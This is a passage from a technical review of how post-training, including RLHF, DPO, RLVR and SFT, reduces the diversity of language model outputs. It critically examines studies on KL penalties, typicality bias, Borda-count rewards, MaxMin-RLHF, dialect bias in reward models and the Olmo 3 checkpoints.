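Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time, and a single wrong answer, standing in for all errors, 60% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0, both correct answers start with an advantage of 0.6, so their logits initially rise at rates of 0.18 and 0.06. Under the equation, by the time the wrong answer's probability falls to 1%, the ratio between the correct answers has grown from 3:1 to about 24:1. The rarer one first rises to about 12% and then drops to 4%, whereas the optimum with a weak KL penalty would give it about 25%. Training on a pass-or-fail check can therefore suppress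 a correct answer even though the objective rewards both correct answers equally.

The theorem doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm. If all answers have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. The result also depends on the update rule. In this simplified model, the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, keeps the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers constant. Collapse therefore results from combining the objective with a particular update rule.

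Sinha and colleagues also say that the favoured answer's lead grows exponentially, but this doesn't match their equation in the simplest case, where the only answers are coffee and tea. There, the push towards coffee weakens as tea becomes rare. Starting from 60% coffee and 40% tea, with a reward gap of 0.04, it takes roughly nine times as long to bring tea down to 1% as to 10%, and roughly nine times as long again to reach 0.1%. Tea still disappears eventually, but much more slowly than it would if coffee's lead grew exponentially.

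A KL penalty adds a term to the equation that pulls the model back towards the reference model. The authors accept that this opposes collapse but say it needs careful tuning. The term also contains the factor pᵢ, so once an answer is rare, the penalty changes its logit only slowly. This may partly explain why the runs with 1 and 2 failed to recover, though that experiment didn't test the mechanism directly.

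Sinha and colleagues illustrate the feedback on a grid with two end points, A and B, that carry the same reward. There are 35 routes to A and 7 to B. They trained an agent with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that scores each sample against others in its group, and added an entropy bonus. The agent found both end points early in training, but by the end nearly every episode finished at A. Choosing evenly among the 42 routes would have led to B 17% of the time. In language, ideas that a model can phrase in many ways may have a similar advantage. To correct for the number of routes, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the estimated frequency of its outcome.

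### Does a non-zero probability protect an answer?

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use the formula for the KL optimum to argue that the penalty prevents a model from collapsing onto one answer or a few. They train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them, and they want the first to keep its errors varied. They reason that the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero and an exponential is always positive, so the optimum also gives every answer a probability above zero.

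The proof is correct about which answers remain possible, but it puts no useful limit on how rare they become. Juneja and colleagues give the first model a reward of 1 for an error that escapes detection and 0 for one that doesn't, with a penalty weight of 0.01. If two errors are equally likely under the reference model, but one always escapes and the other never does, the KL formula makes the first e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the second. Juneja and colleagues also use an entropy bonus of the same weight, which reduces the factor to e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. At a billion samples per second, the error that never escapes would still appear only about once every 160,000 years.

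In Juneja and colleagues' game, the first model is supposed to stop producing errors that are easy to detect, but it would also stop producing a valid answer that scored one point too low. They note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-scoring answers as the penalty weight approaches zero.

A softmax never produces an exact zero, so even a model trained on reward alone keeps every answer possible after any finite amount of training. What the KL penalty adds is a minimum that depends on β. At the optimum, an answer keeps at least

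exp(−(R_max − R(y))/β)

of its reference probability, where R_max is the highest reward. An answer that scores β below the best keeps at least 37% of its original probability. For one that scores ten times β below the best, the guarantee falls to 0.005%. With raters split 51 to 49 and an even reference, β = 0.04 leaves tea at 27%, which users would certainly notice. At β = 0.01 they would need about 165 draws for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

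### What the theory leaves out

Xiao and colleagues assume that the model can represent any distribution of answers and that training finds the best distribution. Real training is finite, and stopping early can leave a model much closer to its reference than the formula predicts. They accept that early stopping reduces the bias but object that the target remains biased. In their runs with Llama-2-7B under an ordinary KL penalty, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 reduced entropy from 1.05 to 0.92, a small change in the direction the theory predicts.

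Limited sampling can further disadvantage rare answers. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' experiments, on creative questions, the model produced five replies per prompt on each of three passes through the training data, or fifteen in total. A joke with a probability of one in ten thousand has about a 0.15% chance of appearing among those fifteen replies, if its probability doesn't change during training. The formula for the optimum counts the joke's reward in full, even though the model will almost certainly never produce the joke in training.

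A language model produces every answer with the same weights rather than having a separate logit for each, so rewarding one joke changes the probabilities of others it never sampled, including jokes on other topics. This could help an unusual joke if training rewards something similar, or hurt it if a popular opening line becomes more likely across prompts. Calculations that treat each answer separately can't predict which will happen.

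Since the model writes one token at a time, small changes compound. If training raises the odds of the favoured token by 30% at each of ten choices, the favoured answer's advantage grows nearly 14-fold. A change at the first token can affect many answers at once. For example, if training makes an unusual opening word rarer, every joke that begins with that word becomes rarer too.

Finally, the theory assumes that every possible string of tokens has a sensible reward. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 2.5 billion two-token replies, nearly all meaningless. When Xiao and colleagues trained this model with the entropy bonus that should match preferences exactly, it stopped producing natural text. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the tokens are, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. Their practical version uses the reference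 model to determine which replies count as meaningful, so it still depends on the model whose bias they set out to remove.

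## Audits of preference data and reward models

The formulas above take each answer's reward as given, but the reward may undervalue a valid answer before any training begins. Researchers test for this by checking which answers raters chose and by scoring pairs of texts that differ in one known way.

### Familiarity as a tie-breaker

Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis of typicality bias on findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. They write the reward as

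r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε,

where r_true is the answer's real quality, log π_ref(y) is its log-probability under a base model and ε is noise. The log-probability serves as a measure of familiarity, since a base model gives high probability to text that resembles what people usually write. If α is positive, the more familiar of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

To separate familiarity from quality, one study used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters marked each response for correctness and, separately, for overall helpfulness. It took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness mark. It measured each response's familiarity by its average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. A logistic regression then used the difference between the two responses' averages to predict which had the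 higher helpfulness mark.

The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A difference in familiarity of one standard deviation raised a response's odds of being the more helpful one by 42% to 47%. Its chance of being more helpful rose from about 41% when it was one standard deviation less familiar than its rival to about 59% when it was one standard deviation more familiar. A regression on all 28,283 pairs that included the difference in correctness gave slightly lower estimates of α, 0.46 and 0.49.

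They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and counted how often the preferred response was the more probable one under five base models. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, compared with 50% by chance. The lowest rate is within sampling error of 50%, although the paper describes the rates as 4 to 12 points above chance. These counts don't control for correctness. GPT-4 produced the labels in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, so those labels can't show what human raters favour.

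Under a fair score, equally good jokes keep the ratio they had in the reference model. With the typicality term, the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

In Zhang and colleagues' account, training favours the more familiar of two equally good answers because it raises the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model to the power γ. At α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, so a joke that was three times as common as an equally good one becomes about 1,600 times as common.

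This calculation probably overstates the effect, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text while the regression used the average per token. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for answers of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). For two 20-token jokes, the ratio of 3 to 1 then grows only to about 4 to 1 at β = 0.1, though it reaches about 69 to 1 at β = 0.01. The bias can still decide between equally good answers, but its effect depends heavily on β and answer length. In the version of the paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Zhang and colleagues still claim that typicality bias plays a central role in mode collapse. The regression by itself supports a weaker claim, that raters' marks contain such a bias.

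### Is familiar text simply better?

Raters may be right to favour familiar text, since it may be easier to understand and therefore more helpful. In that case, α measures a part of quality that the correctness mark leaves out.

Matching the pairs on correctness addresses one version of this objection, that familiar answers are more often true, but it doesn't control for clarity, grammar or length. Length could matter because raters often favour longer answers, which also tend to have a higher average log-probability, since later tokens have more context and are usually easier to predict.

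The objection is strongest for practical questions, such as a request to explain a tax form, where the answer should be predictable. It is weaker for jokes, which depend partly on surprise. The published estimates pool all kinds of prompts, so they can't show whether raters also reward familiarity where it has no practical use.

A cleaner test would change one property of an answer and leave the rest alone. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does this in a benchmark for model judges (language models that grade or compare answers). For each type of bias, it takes 500 pairs of answers from a human preference dataset and edits them to change an irrelevant feature while keeping quality the same. One of these biases is a preference for specific details such as figures and technical terms. Familiarity would be harder to isolate, because making a sentence's wording unusual often makes it less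 clear.

### What one score does when raters disagree

Even without typicality bias, a score may misrepresent raters who want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. Developers normally pool everyone's comparisons, so the reward model gives each answer a single score for all raters.

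They prove that this number ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. For a set A of possible answers, the Borda count of answer a is

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ P(a preferred to b),

where the sum runs over every b in A, and an answer counts as 0.5 against itself. It is the average share of raters who would choose a over a randomly drawn alternative. The reason is that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model matches each answer's average win rate, and an answer's predicted win rate rises with its score.

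This differs from majority rule. Suppose there are three drinks, and 60% of raters rank coffee first, tea second and green tea third. The other 40% rank tea first, green tea second and coffee third.

| Answer | Against coffee | Against tea | Against green tea | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Tea | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| Green tea | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

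Tea gets the highest reward although 60% of raters prefer coffee to both tea and green tea. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to their comparisons predicts that 58% of raters would choose tea over coffee, when only 40% would. Without green tea in the comparisons, coffee would get the highest reward. An answer's reward can therefore depend on which other answers raters saw, and a reward model can be wrong about a pair even with unlimited data on that pair.

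Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly people feel, because every comparison counts equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If that information were worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and −1 point to the others, its average benefit would be 1.2 points. But 80% of users would still vote against it, and the chatbot would learn to mention it less.

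When raters disagree because hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, the learned scores still rank answers by their average value to raters. When the noise differs between answers, no algorithm that sees only comparisons can always recover that ranking. These proofs assume that developers draw pairs uniformly from all possible answers. In practice, the pairs often come from the model's own samples, so rare answers seldom enter the comparisons.

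The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They then used reward models to score pairs of safe and harmful responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons and 25.1% for the one trained on both.

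Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one number. The spread shows where raters may be applying different standards. With one version of the method, ranking answers by a score near the bottom of each range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. However, this cautious rule could make suppression worse where tastes are divided, because it penalises any answer that some raters dislike. A drink that half of them love and half hate would lose to one that everybody finds tolerable.

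### The single-reward impossibility result and MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how badly one reward model must serve a particular group of raters. If group u makes up a share η(u) of the raters, the pooled preference for one answer over another is

p* = Σ η(u)p_u,

a weighted average of the groups' preferences. A reward model fitted to p* differs from the one that group u would have produced alone. The alignment gap is the amount that group u loses, by its own reward, when a model trains on the pooled reward instead of the group's own. Their theorem puts a minimum on this gap:

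gap ≥ C ε(1 − η(u)) / β².

Here ε measures how much further group u's preferences lie from those of some other group than any remaining group's do, and C collects constants that do not depend on the groups. With two groups, ε is simply the total variation distance between their preferences. The minimum rises as a group becomes smaller or more distinctive, and it is also higher when the KL penalty is weak. (The proof sketch squares the difference between the two reward models, so the printed bound probably should contain the square of ε(1 − η(u)). This would change its size but not its direction.)

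The paper calls this an impossibility result, which is true in the narrow sense that a single reward can't equal two different rewards. The result doesn't imply that minority answers disappear. The bound also applies to the majority, though the majority loses less.

Their alternative first sorts raters into groups without knowing in advance who belongs where. The algorithm starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices, refits each model to its assigned raters, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Then, at each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to maximise that reward minus the usual KL penalty.

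In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because the two preferences are compatible.

In a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users with different tastes. They trained each reward model on a mixture of the two groups' preferences and checked how often it predicted the users' choices.

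| Majority to minority users | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the loss in accuracy on the minority's preferences occurred between an even split and a 2-to-1 majority. At 10 to 1, the reward model predicted those preferences less accurately than chance, so it was mostly applying the majority's preferences to the minority.

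They then trained Tulu2-7B on such rewards and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untuned version. Averaged over three pairs of groups, the tuned model won on the minority's preferences 45% of the time with a single reward from a 10 to 1 mixture, 53% with a single reward from an even mixture and 57% with MaxMin. The MaxMin reward models appear to have been trained on preferences from evenly divided users. If so, more than half of MaxMin's improvement over the 10 to 1 mixture came from balancing the raters and the rest from the new objective. The comparisons used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of more than ten points, and no real users took part.

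Protecting the worst-off group also doesn't necessarily preserve variety. Suppose coffee drinkers and tea drinkers each give their own drink a reward of 1 and the other drink 0. Even when tea drinkers make up 5% of the population, MaxMin favours recommending each drink half the time, which gives each group an average reward of 0.5. But if both groups give hot chocolate 0.6, a model trained with a weak KL penalty would recommend it almost every time. Both groups' average reward would rise, but the model would rarely recommend either group's favourite.

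### Dialect audits

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 released reward models for bias by comparing texts in African American Language (AAL), a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak, with versions in what they call White Mainstream English. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, from a standard test set for reward models and used rules to translate them into AAL. AAL speakers had checked the rules in earlier work and rated texts translated this way 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

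Every reward model was less accurate at picking the preferred response when the prompt and both responses were in AAL than when they were in mainstream English. Accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. In one example, someone asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal higher when the exchange was in mainstream English, but scored a response that revealed the PIN higher when it was in AAL.

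All 17 reward models tested scored mainstream English responses higher than their translations into African American Language (AAL), by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. When the prompt was in AAL, all of them still scored a mainstream reply above an AAL one, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. Training a language model on these scores would reward it for answering AAL speakers in mainstream English.

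The results for text written by people were much less consistent. In 2,365 pairs of AAL texts and mainstream versions, mostly tweets, six reward models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no significant difference. Awkward translations may therefore explain part of the large gap in the first test. But reward models normally score chatbot replies to prompts, and the human-written texts had no prompts and did not resemble such replies. Mire and colleagues call for a set of prompts and responses written by AAL speakers, which would provide better evidence than either test.

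It is also unclear which reply AAL speakers would want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Some users may prefer mainstream replies, but if a scorer always rates those higher, other users have little chance of getting anything else.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models, with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, on reasoning problems written in both standard English and African American Language (AAL). Only the dialect of the question changed. Eight models gave significantly different scores overall for the two dialects, but the direction of the difference depended on the task. Across the models, algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in AAL. No task showed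 an effect larger than 0.25 standard deviations. The models also scored individual tokens as one-word answers, and gave higher rewards to tokens that occurred only in the AAL texts than to those that occurred only in the standard English texts, so they don't simply penalise dialect words.

These results don't contradict the earlier audit, because Yang compares rewards across two versions of a question, whereas RLHF compares answers to the same question. If a reward model takes two points off every answer to an AAL question, the deduction cancels out in the formula for the optimum, so no answer becomes less likely. Mire and colleagues' test of AAL and mainstream replies to one prompt is more relevant to suppression, since it measures the difference that training acts on.

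The published gaps can't be used to predict the size of the loss, because they are in standard deviations and the formula uses the raw difference in reward divided by β. A base model may also rarely reply in AAL before this training, which would leave little to remove. Neither study trained a language model on the scores, and Yang notes that her experiments can't identify where in training the disparities arise.

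Model judges may have a related problem. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that language models rated tweets in AAL less favourably than tweets in standard English, and that the difference grew when a prompt showed both together. Judges that choose between two answers also see them side by side. But the models in this study rated traits, not answer quality, so the result is only a reason to test such judges for the same effect.

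### Scores for contested answers

Dialect is one known source of disagreement, but people also differ over ordinary requests for ideas or stories. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of model answers to open-ended questions, with 25 people judging each of 1,250 items. Some rated a single answer and others chose between two. Reward models, model judges and other language models followed the human ratings less closely when answers were of similar overall quality and annotators disagreed about them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute that paper's claims about how similar models' outputs are, but do not examine this finding.

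Jiang and colleagues conclude that current methods assume a single, shared idea of quality. That may be right, but even an unbiased scorer would probably do worse on these items. When all the answers are about equally good, their average ratings are close together, so small errors can change their order. The human averages are uncertain too. If 55% of people prefer one answer, a panel of 25 will favour the other about three times in ten.

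Audits would be more informative if they checked how large a gap the scorer puts between contested answers. If preferences split 51 to 49, the right gap is 0.04. A scorer that gives a gap of 1 treats this near tie as a 73 to 27 preference, and at β = 0.1 that gap alone multiplies the favoured answer's odds by about 22,000.

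## Training experiments with human-preference objectives

A biased reward model affects users only when someone trains a language model on its scores or uses them to choose replies. Comparisons of a model before and after such training depend on the starting point, because the model may have lost much of its variety before that training begins.

### Early comparisons of SFT and RLHF

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares SFT with RLHF on two base models, trained to summarise text and to follow instructions. The models were tested on familiar prompts and on prompts that differed from the training data. The RLHF models did better than the SFT models on unfamiliar prompts, especially those least like the training data, but by several measures their answers were significantly less varied. Kirk and colleagues describe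 this as a trade-off between generalisation and diversity.

Kirk and colleagues also included best-of-n, a useful control because it leaves the language model unchanged. If RLHF narrows the answers and best-of-n does not, a preference for highly rated answers can't fully explain the narrowing. The diversity finding, however, is a comparison of RLHF with SFT, so it shows how much diversity RLHF removed beyond SFT but not how much SFT had already removed.

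*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) measures diversity after each stage of a typical training process. It distinguishes how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token from how much its complete replies differ. SFT and reward-based training affected the two quantities differently, so measuring one doesn't replace measuring the other. For example, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one token at every position after the first can still give varied replies if different first tokens lead to different content, while a model that spreads its probability over many wordings can make the same point every time.

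By 2026, studies had traced the loss of output diversity to different stages of post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites studies that attributed it to DPO in stories, to the reward stage in creative tasks and to SFT in reasoning. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since the studies used different models and training data. The Olmo 3 models allowed a closer comparison because their developers published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage.

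### Three training routes from one Olmo 3 base model

The 13 checkpoints are the base model and the models trained from it by three routes. For the Think models, SFT used about 2.3 million answers from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Each answer included a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final reply. For the Instruct models, SFT used about 2.2 million examples without chains of thought, drawn from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both routes continued with DPO and then RLVR. The other six models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RLVR.

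The researchers tested all 13 on 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, code, stories and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and removed any chain of thought before comparing the answers. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, averaged over the tasks, in percentage points of the base model's value.

| Route | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity retained |
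|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

In the Think route, imitation accounts for the entire net loss of diversity, and the effects of the two stages that optimise preferences or scores cancel out. By the Vendi score, sixteen answers from the base model amounted to about 3.4 effective answers on average, compared with about 1.8 for the finished Think and Instruct models. Sampling settings can't explain a gap this large. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6. The developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, but using the lower temperature reduced its embedding distance by only 11%.

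The Instruct row is easy to misread because Instruct-SFT started from the Think-SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. The model's diversity, as a share of the base model's, was 38% after Think-SFT, 62% after Instruct-SFT, 39% after DPO and 34% after RLVR. The first round of SFT therefore removed most of the diversity, and the second, which used different examples, restored 24 points.

This is good evidence that diversity can fall after training without optimisation against a score, but weaker evidence about which feature of the examples matters. The researchers attribute the fall to the narrow range of sources, though they leave a direct test of the data to future work. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) also reports that fine-tuning on synthetic data from diverse sources can reduce the collapse. But the two sets of Olmo examples differ in more than the number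 of sources. The Instruct set also lacks reasoning and includes examples of models calling software functions. In addition, retraining a model that produces a narrow range of outputs on almost any new material might make those outputs more varied.

Optimising against a score may also have narrowed Think's answers indirectly. DeepSeek-R1, one of the two models that Think was trained to imitate, had gone through reinforcement learning. If that training had narrowed DeepSeek-R1's answers, Think would have learned the same narrower range by imitation, without being optimised against a score itself.

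### Where preference training cost more

In the Instruct route, DPO removed 37% of the diversity that remained after SFT, compared with about 11% in the Think route. The drop was particularly large for summaries. The mean distance between Instruct's summaries of XSum news articles fell from 0.28 to 0.08 during DPO.

The model that judged the summaries rated Instruct's XSum summaries above the reference summaries 52% of the time before DPO and 94% afterwards. Some of the lost variety may therefore have consisted of poor summaries. Only checking the individual summaries would show how many good ones were lost too.

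DPO didn't always make answers less varied. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it raised the distance between Instruct's solutions from 0.11 to 0.14. The two routes also used different preference data, since the Instruct pairs included longer conversations and choices made by a GPT model. The larger loss of variety in the Instruct route may be due to the data, to there being more variety left to lose, or to both.

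RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence that optimising a score reduces diversity only a little, because most of these models had not learned much. They solved between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The one clear exception was a model that trained for longer on code. It went from solving 1.6% of HumanEval programming problems at the first attempt to 66.5%, and the average distance between its programs rose slightly.

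### More words, fewer meanings, fewer mistakes

Word variety rose on other prompts as well as story prompts. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested topics, the Think model's EAD rose from 0.24 to 0.74 while the embedding distance fell by 78%. The researchers interpret this as varied phrasing of the same content. That is plausible, but EAD also falls when a single text repeats itself, as base models' outputs often do. Part of the rise may mean only that the trained models stopped repeating themselves within a text.

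The PRISM answers still varied in some respects. By the NLI measure, the Think model's answers contradicted one another slightly on balance, while the Instruct model's did not. The contradictions may reflect a range of positions or mere inconsistency.

On the maths tasks, the study attributes 57% to 64% of the fall to narrowing among correct answers and the rest to the removal of errors. For MBPP, a set of short programming problems, it attributes 38% to narrowing among correct answers. However, the published averages for that benchmark imply 62% to 65%, so 38% is probably the share that came from removing errors.

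These percentages can make a small loss sound large. On GSM8K, the base model had only 1.7 effective answers among its correct solutions, so it had little variety to lose. The comparison also covers different problems for different models, because each figure includes only problems that the model answered correctly at least twice. For a weak base model, those are mostly the easier problems.

To test whether writing out a chain of thought was narrowing the final answers, the researchers made the Think models reply without one. They conclude that this did not recover diversity on any task, but their own figures contradict this for the three summary tasks. On TL;DR, which consists of Reddit posts, the finished Think model's distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it roughly doubled on the other two. The summaries also got worse, so much of the recovered variety may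 be worthless. On the other 12 tasks, distance changed by less than 0.06, which fits the conclusion that training had narrowed the answers themselves.

Both supervised routes ended with about a third of the base model's diversity. The researchers infer from this that the training data determine when diversity is lost but not how much remains. Two routes are weak evidence for a general lower limit on diversity, particularly because one passes through the other's SFT checkpoint and all the models belong to one family.

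### How DPO lowers rejected and unlisted answers

The pull that DPO exerts on a less-favoured answer follows from its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

L = −log σ(m), where m = β[log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l))]

and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards w and away from l. It starts at zero, since the model is then identical to its reference.

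Each update pushes the log-probability of w up and that of l down, both with weight βσ(−m). This weight shrinks as the margin m grows, but slowly when β is small. At β = 0.1, the odds of w over l must grow 22,000-fold before the margin reaches 1, and the weight is then still 54% of its initial value.

Training can suppress an output even when almost half of raters prefer it. If a dataset contains many comparisons of coffee with tea and coffee wins 51% of them, the pushes in the two directions balance at a margin of 0.04. But if the pair appears only once and coffee wins, the loss keeps falling as tea becomes rarer. The single label doesn't show that almost half of all raters would have chosen tea.

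The Olmo study also cites Ma and colleagues on an imbalance in DPO's gradients that suppresses rejected answers. The imbalance arises because the margin depends on the logarithms of the answers' probabilities. Suppose a model gives the preferred answer, coffee, 50% of the time and the rejected answer, tea, 0.5% of the time. Lowering tea's probability by a quarter of a percentage point halves it and adds 0.69β to the margin. Raising coffee's probability by the same amount adds only 0.005β. Lowering tea therefore does about 140 times as much to reduce the loss as raising coffee by the same amount.

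Answers outside the pair can lose probability too. Suppose again that the model has one adjustable logit for each complete answer. DPO raises the logit of w and lowers that of l by the same small amount δ, and it leaves every other logit alone. Because the probabilities must still add up to 1, the log-probability of any other answer changes by approximately

−δ[π(w) − π(l)].

When a model is trained on a comparison between two answers, all other answers become less likely if the preferred answer is more common than the rejected one. For example, a model might answer coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and hot chocolate 20%, and be trained only on the judgement that coffee beats tea. Once coffee's logit has risen by 1 and tea's has fallen by 1, the shares are 81%, 7% and 12%. Hot chocolate has lost two-fifths of its probability, although no rater compared it with anything. If the preferred answer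 is the rarer of the two, the other answers gain probability at first.

In this simplified model, the preferred answer always becomes more likely, but in a real model it can become less likely because all answers depend on the same weights. The Olmo study cites Razin and colleagues for this effect, called likelihood displacement, in which probability moves to answers nobody intended to promote.

For example, two replies may open with the same sentence and differ only later. Training that lowers the rejected reply's probability can make the shared opening less likely, which also lowers the preferred reply's probability. If the preferred reply drops from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 8% to 0.5%, the ratio between them grows from 1.25 to 10, and the loss goes down as intended. But 12.5 percentage points of probability have moved to replies outside the pair, which may be good or bad, since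 DPO's loss doesn't measure them.

By the same algebra, the gap in implicit reward between the two answers starts at zero in every model, and the weight on DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap grows. This casts doubt on the Olmo researchers' explanation for DPO's small effect in the Think route. They write that the gradient is proportional to the gap, and that the gap is small in a model that has already collapsed. The effect may instead have been small because the two answers were very similar, since raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other can then largely cancel, but the researchers did not measure the gradients.

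### Training towards one side of a disagreement

The Olmo data mix thousands of preferences, so the experiment can't follow what happens to a particular minority view. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, made this possible by training models only to favour one side of a disagreement. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas with two reasonable actions each, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving the itinerary open. The dilemmas cover six cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. Training a separate model towards each side of each value took 12 runs per setting.

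The researchers held out 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family. They measured a model's default, the action it favours when the prompt mentions no perspective. They counted a question as steerable if the model picked the matching action whichever side it was told to follow, and as recognised if the model could say which action matched a description of each side.

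SFT on multiple-choice answers from one side was enough to drastically change Llama-3.1. The last column shows the same models after the researchers tried to repair them.

| Share of test questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognised for both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

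The first default figure must be 50% because the runs cover both sides of every value. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 also came to favour the trained side on nearly all questions early in training. The effect was just as strong on the work and family questions, so the models had not merely memorised answers to particular dilemmas. Here too, imitation alone produced the effect, without any score.

The default figure is the share of questions on which the trained side is the more probable answer. A model that gives that side a 51% probability on every question therefore scores 100%, the same as a model that never gives the other side. The free-text results are more informative about how one-sided the answers are. A model judge rated written answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 fully supports the trained side. The average for unprompted answers rose from 4.0 to 6.1.

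The loss of the other view was also much smaller in free text. When the models were prompted to argue for the side they had not been trained on, support for that side fell from 6.3 to 5.1, still well above neutral. The models could argue for that side in their own words, but they almost never chose the matching option when given two.

### Weaker penalties and divided raters

Dierking and colleagues repeated the experiment with RLHF on Llama-3.1. Each question had only two possible answers, so they could compute the average reward and the KL penalty exactly instead of estimating them from sampled answers. They tested penalty weights from 0.2 down to 0.001 (their β is the inverse of this weight).

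With unanimous labels, the models favoured the trained side on 52% of questions at β = 0.2, 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02. At lower values of β, the figure varied between 86% and 96%. As the formula for the optimum predicts, models trained with the two strongest penalties mostly stayed on whichever side Llama-3.1 had originally favoured, even when they were trained towards the other.

The researchers then simulated disagreement by reversing the label on a random 25% or 45% of the training questions.

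| Labels for the trained side | Default at β = 0.2 | Default at β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52% | 92% |
| 75% | 58% | 93% |
| 55% | 47% | 70% |

Under the weak penalty, a 75% majority had the same effect as unanimity. The minority's labels had already lost most of their influence in the reward model. Each question had only one label, so the reward model learned which side usually won but didn't learn that individual questions were divided. It scored the majority's side higher on 83% to 100% of the test questions, depending on the value and the topic.

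The result for the 55% majority looks milder, which Dierking and colleagues connect to the small reward gaps, whose medians were 0.01 or less. But a gap of 0.01 at β = 0.001 still multiplies the odds by about 22,000 under the formula. The reward models' inconsistency could explain the result at least as well. They favoured the majority's side on only about two-thirds of the test questions, so a language model that always took the higher-scoring side would end up near the observed 70%, with one side suppressed on some questions and the other side on the rest.

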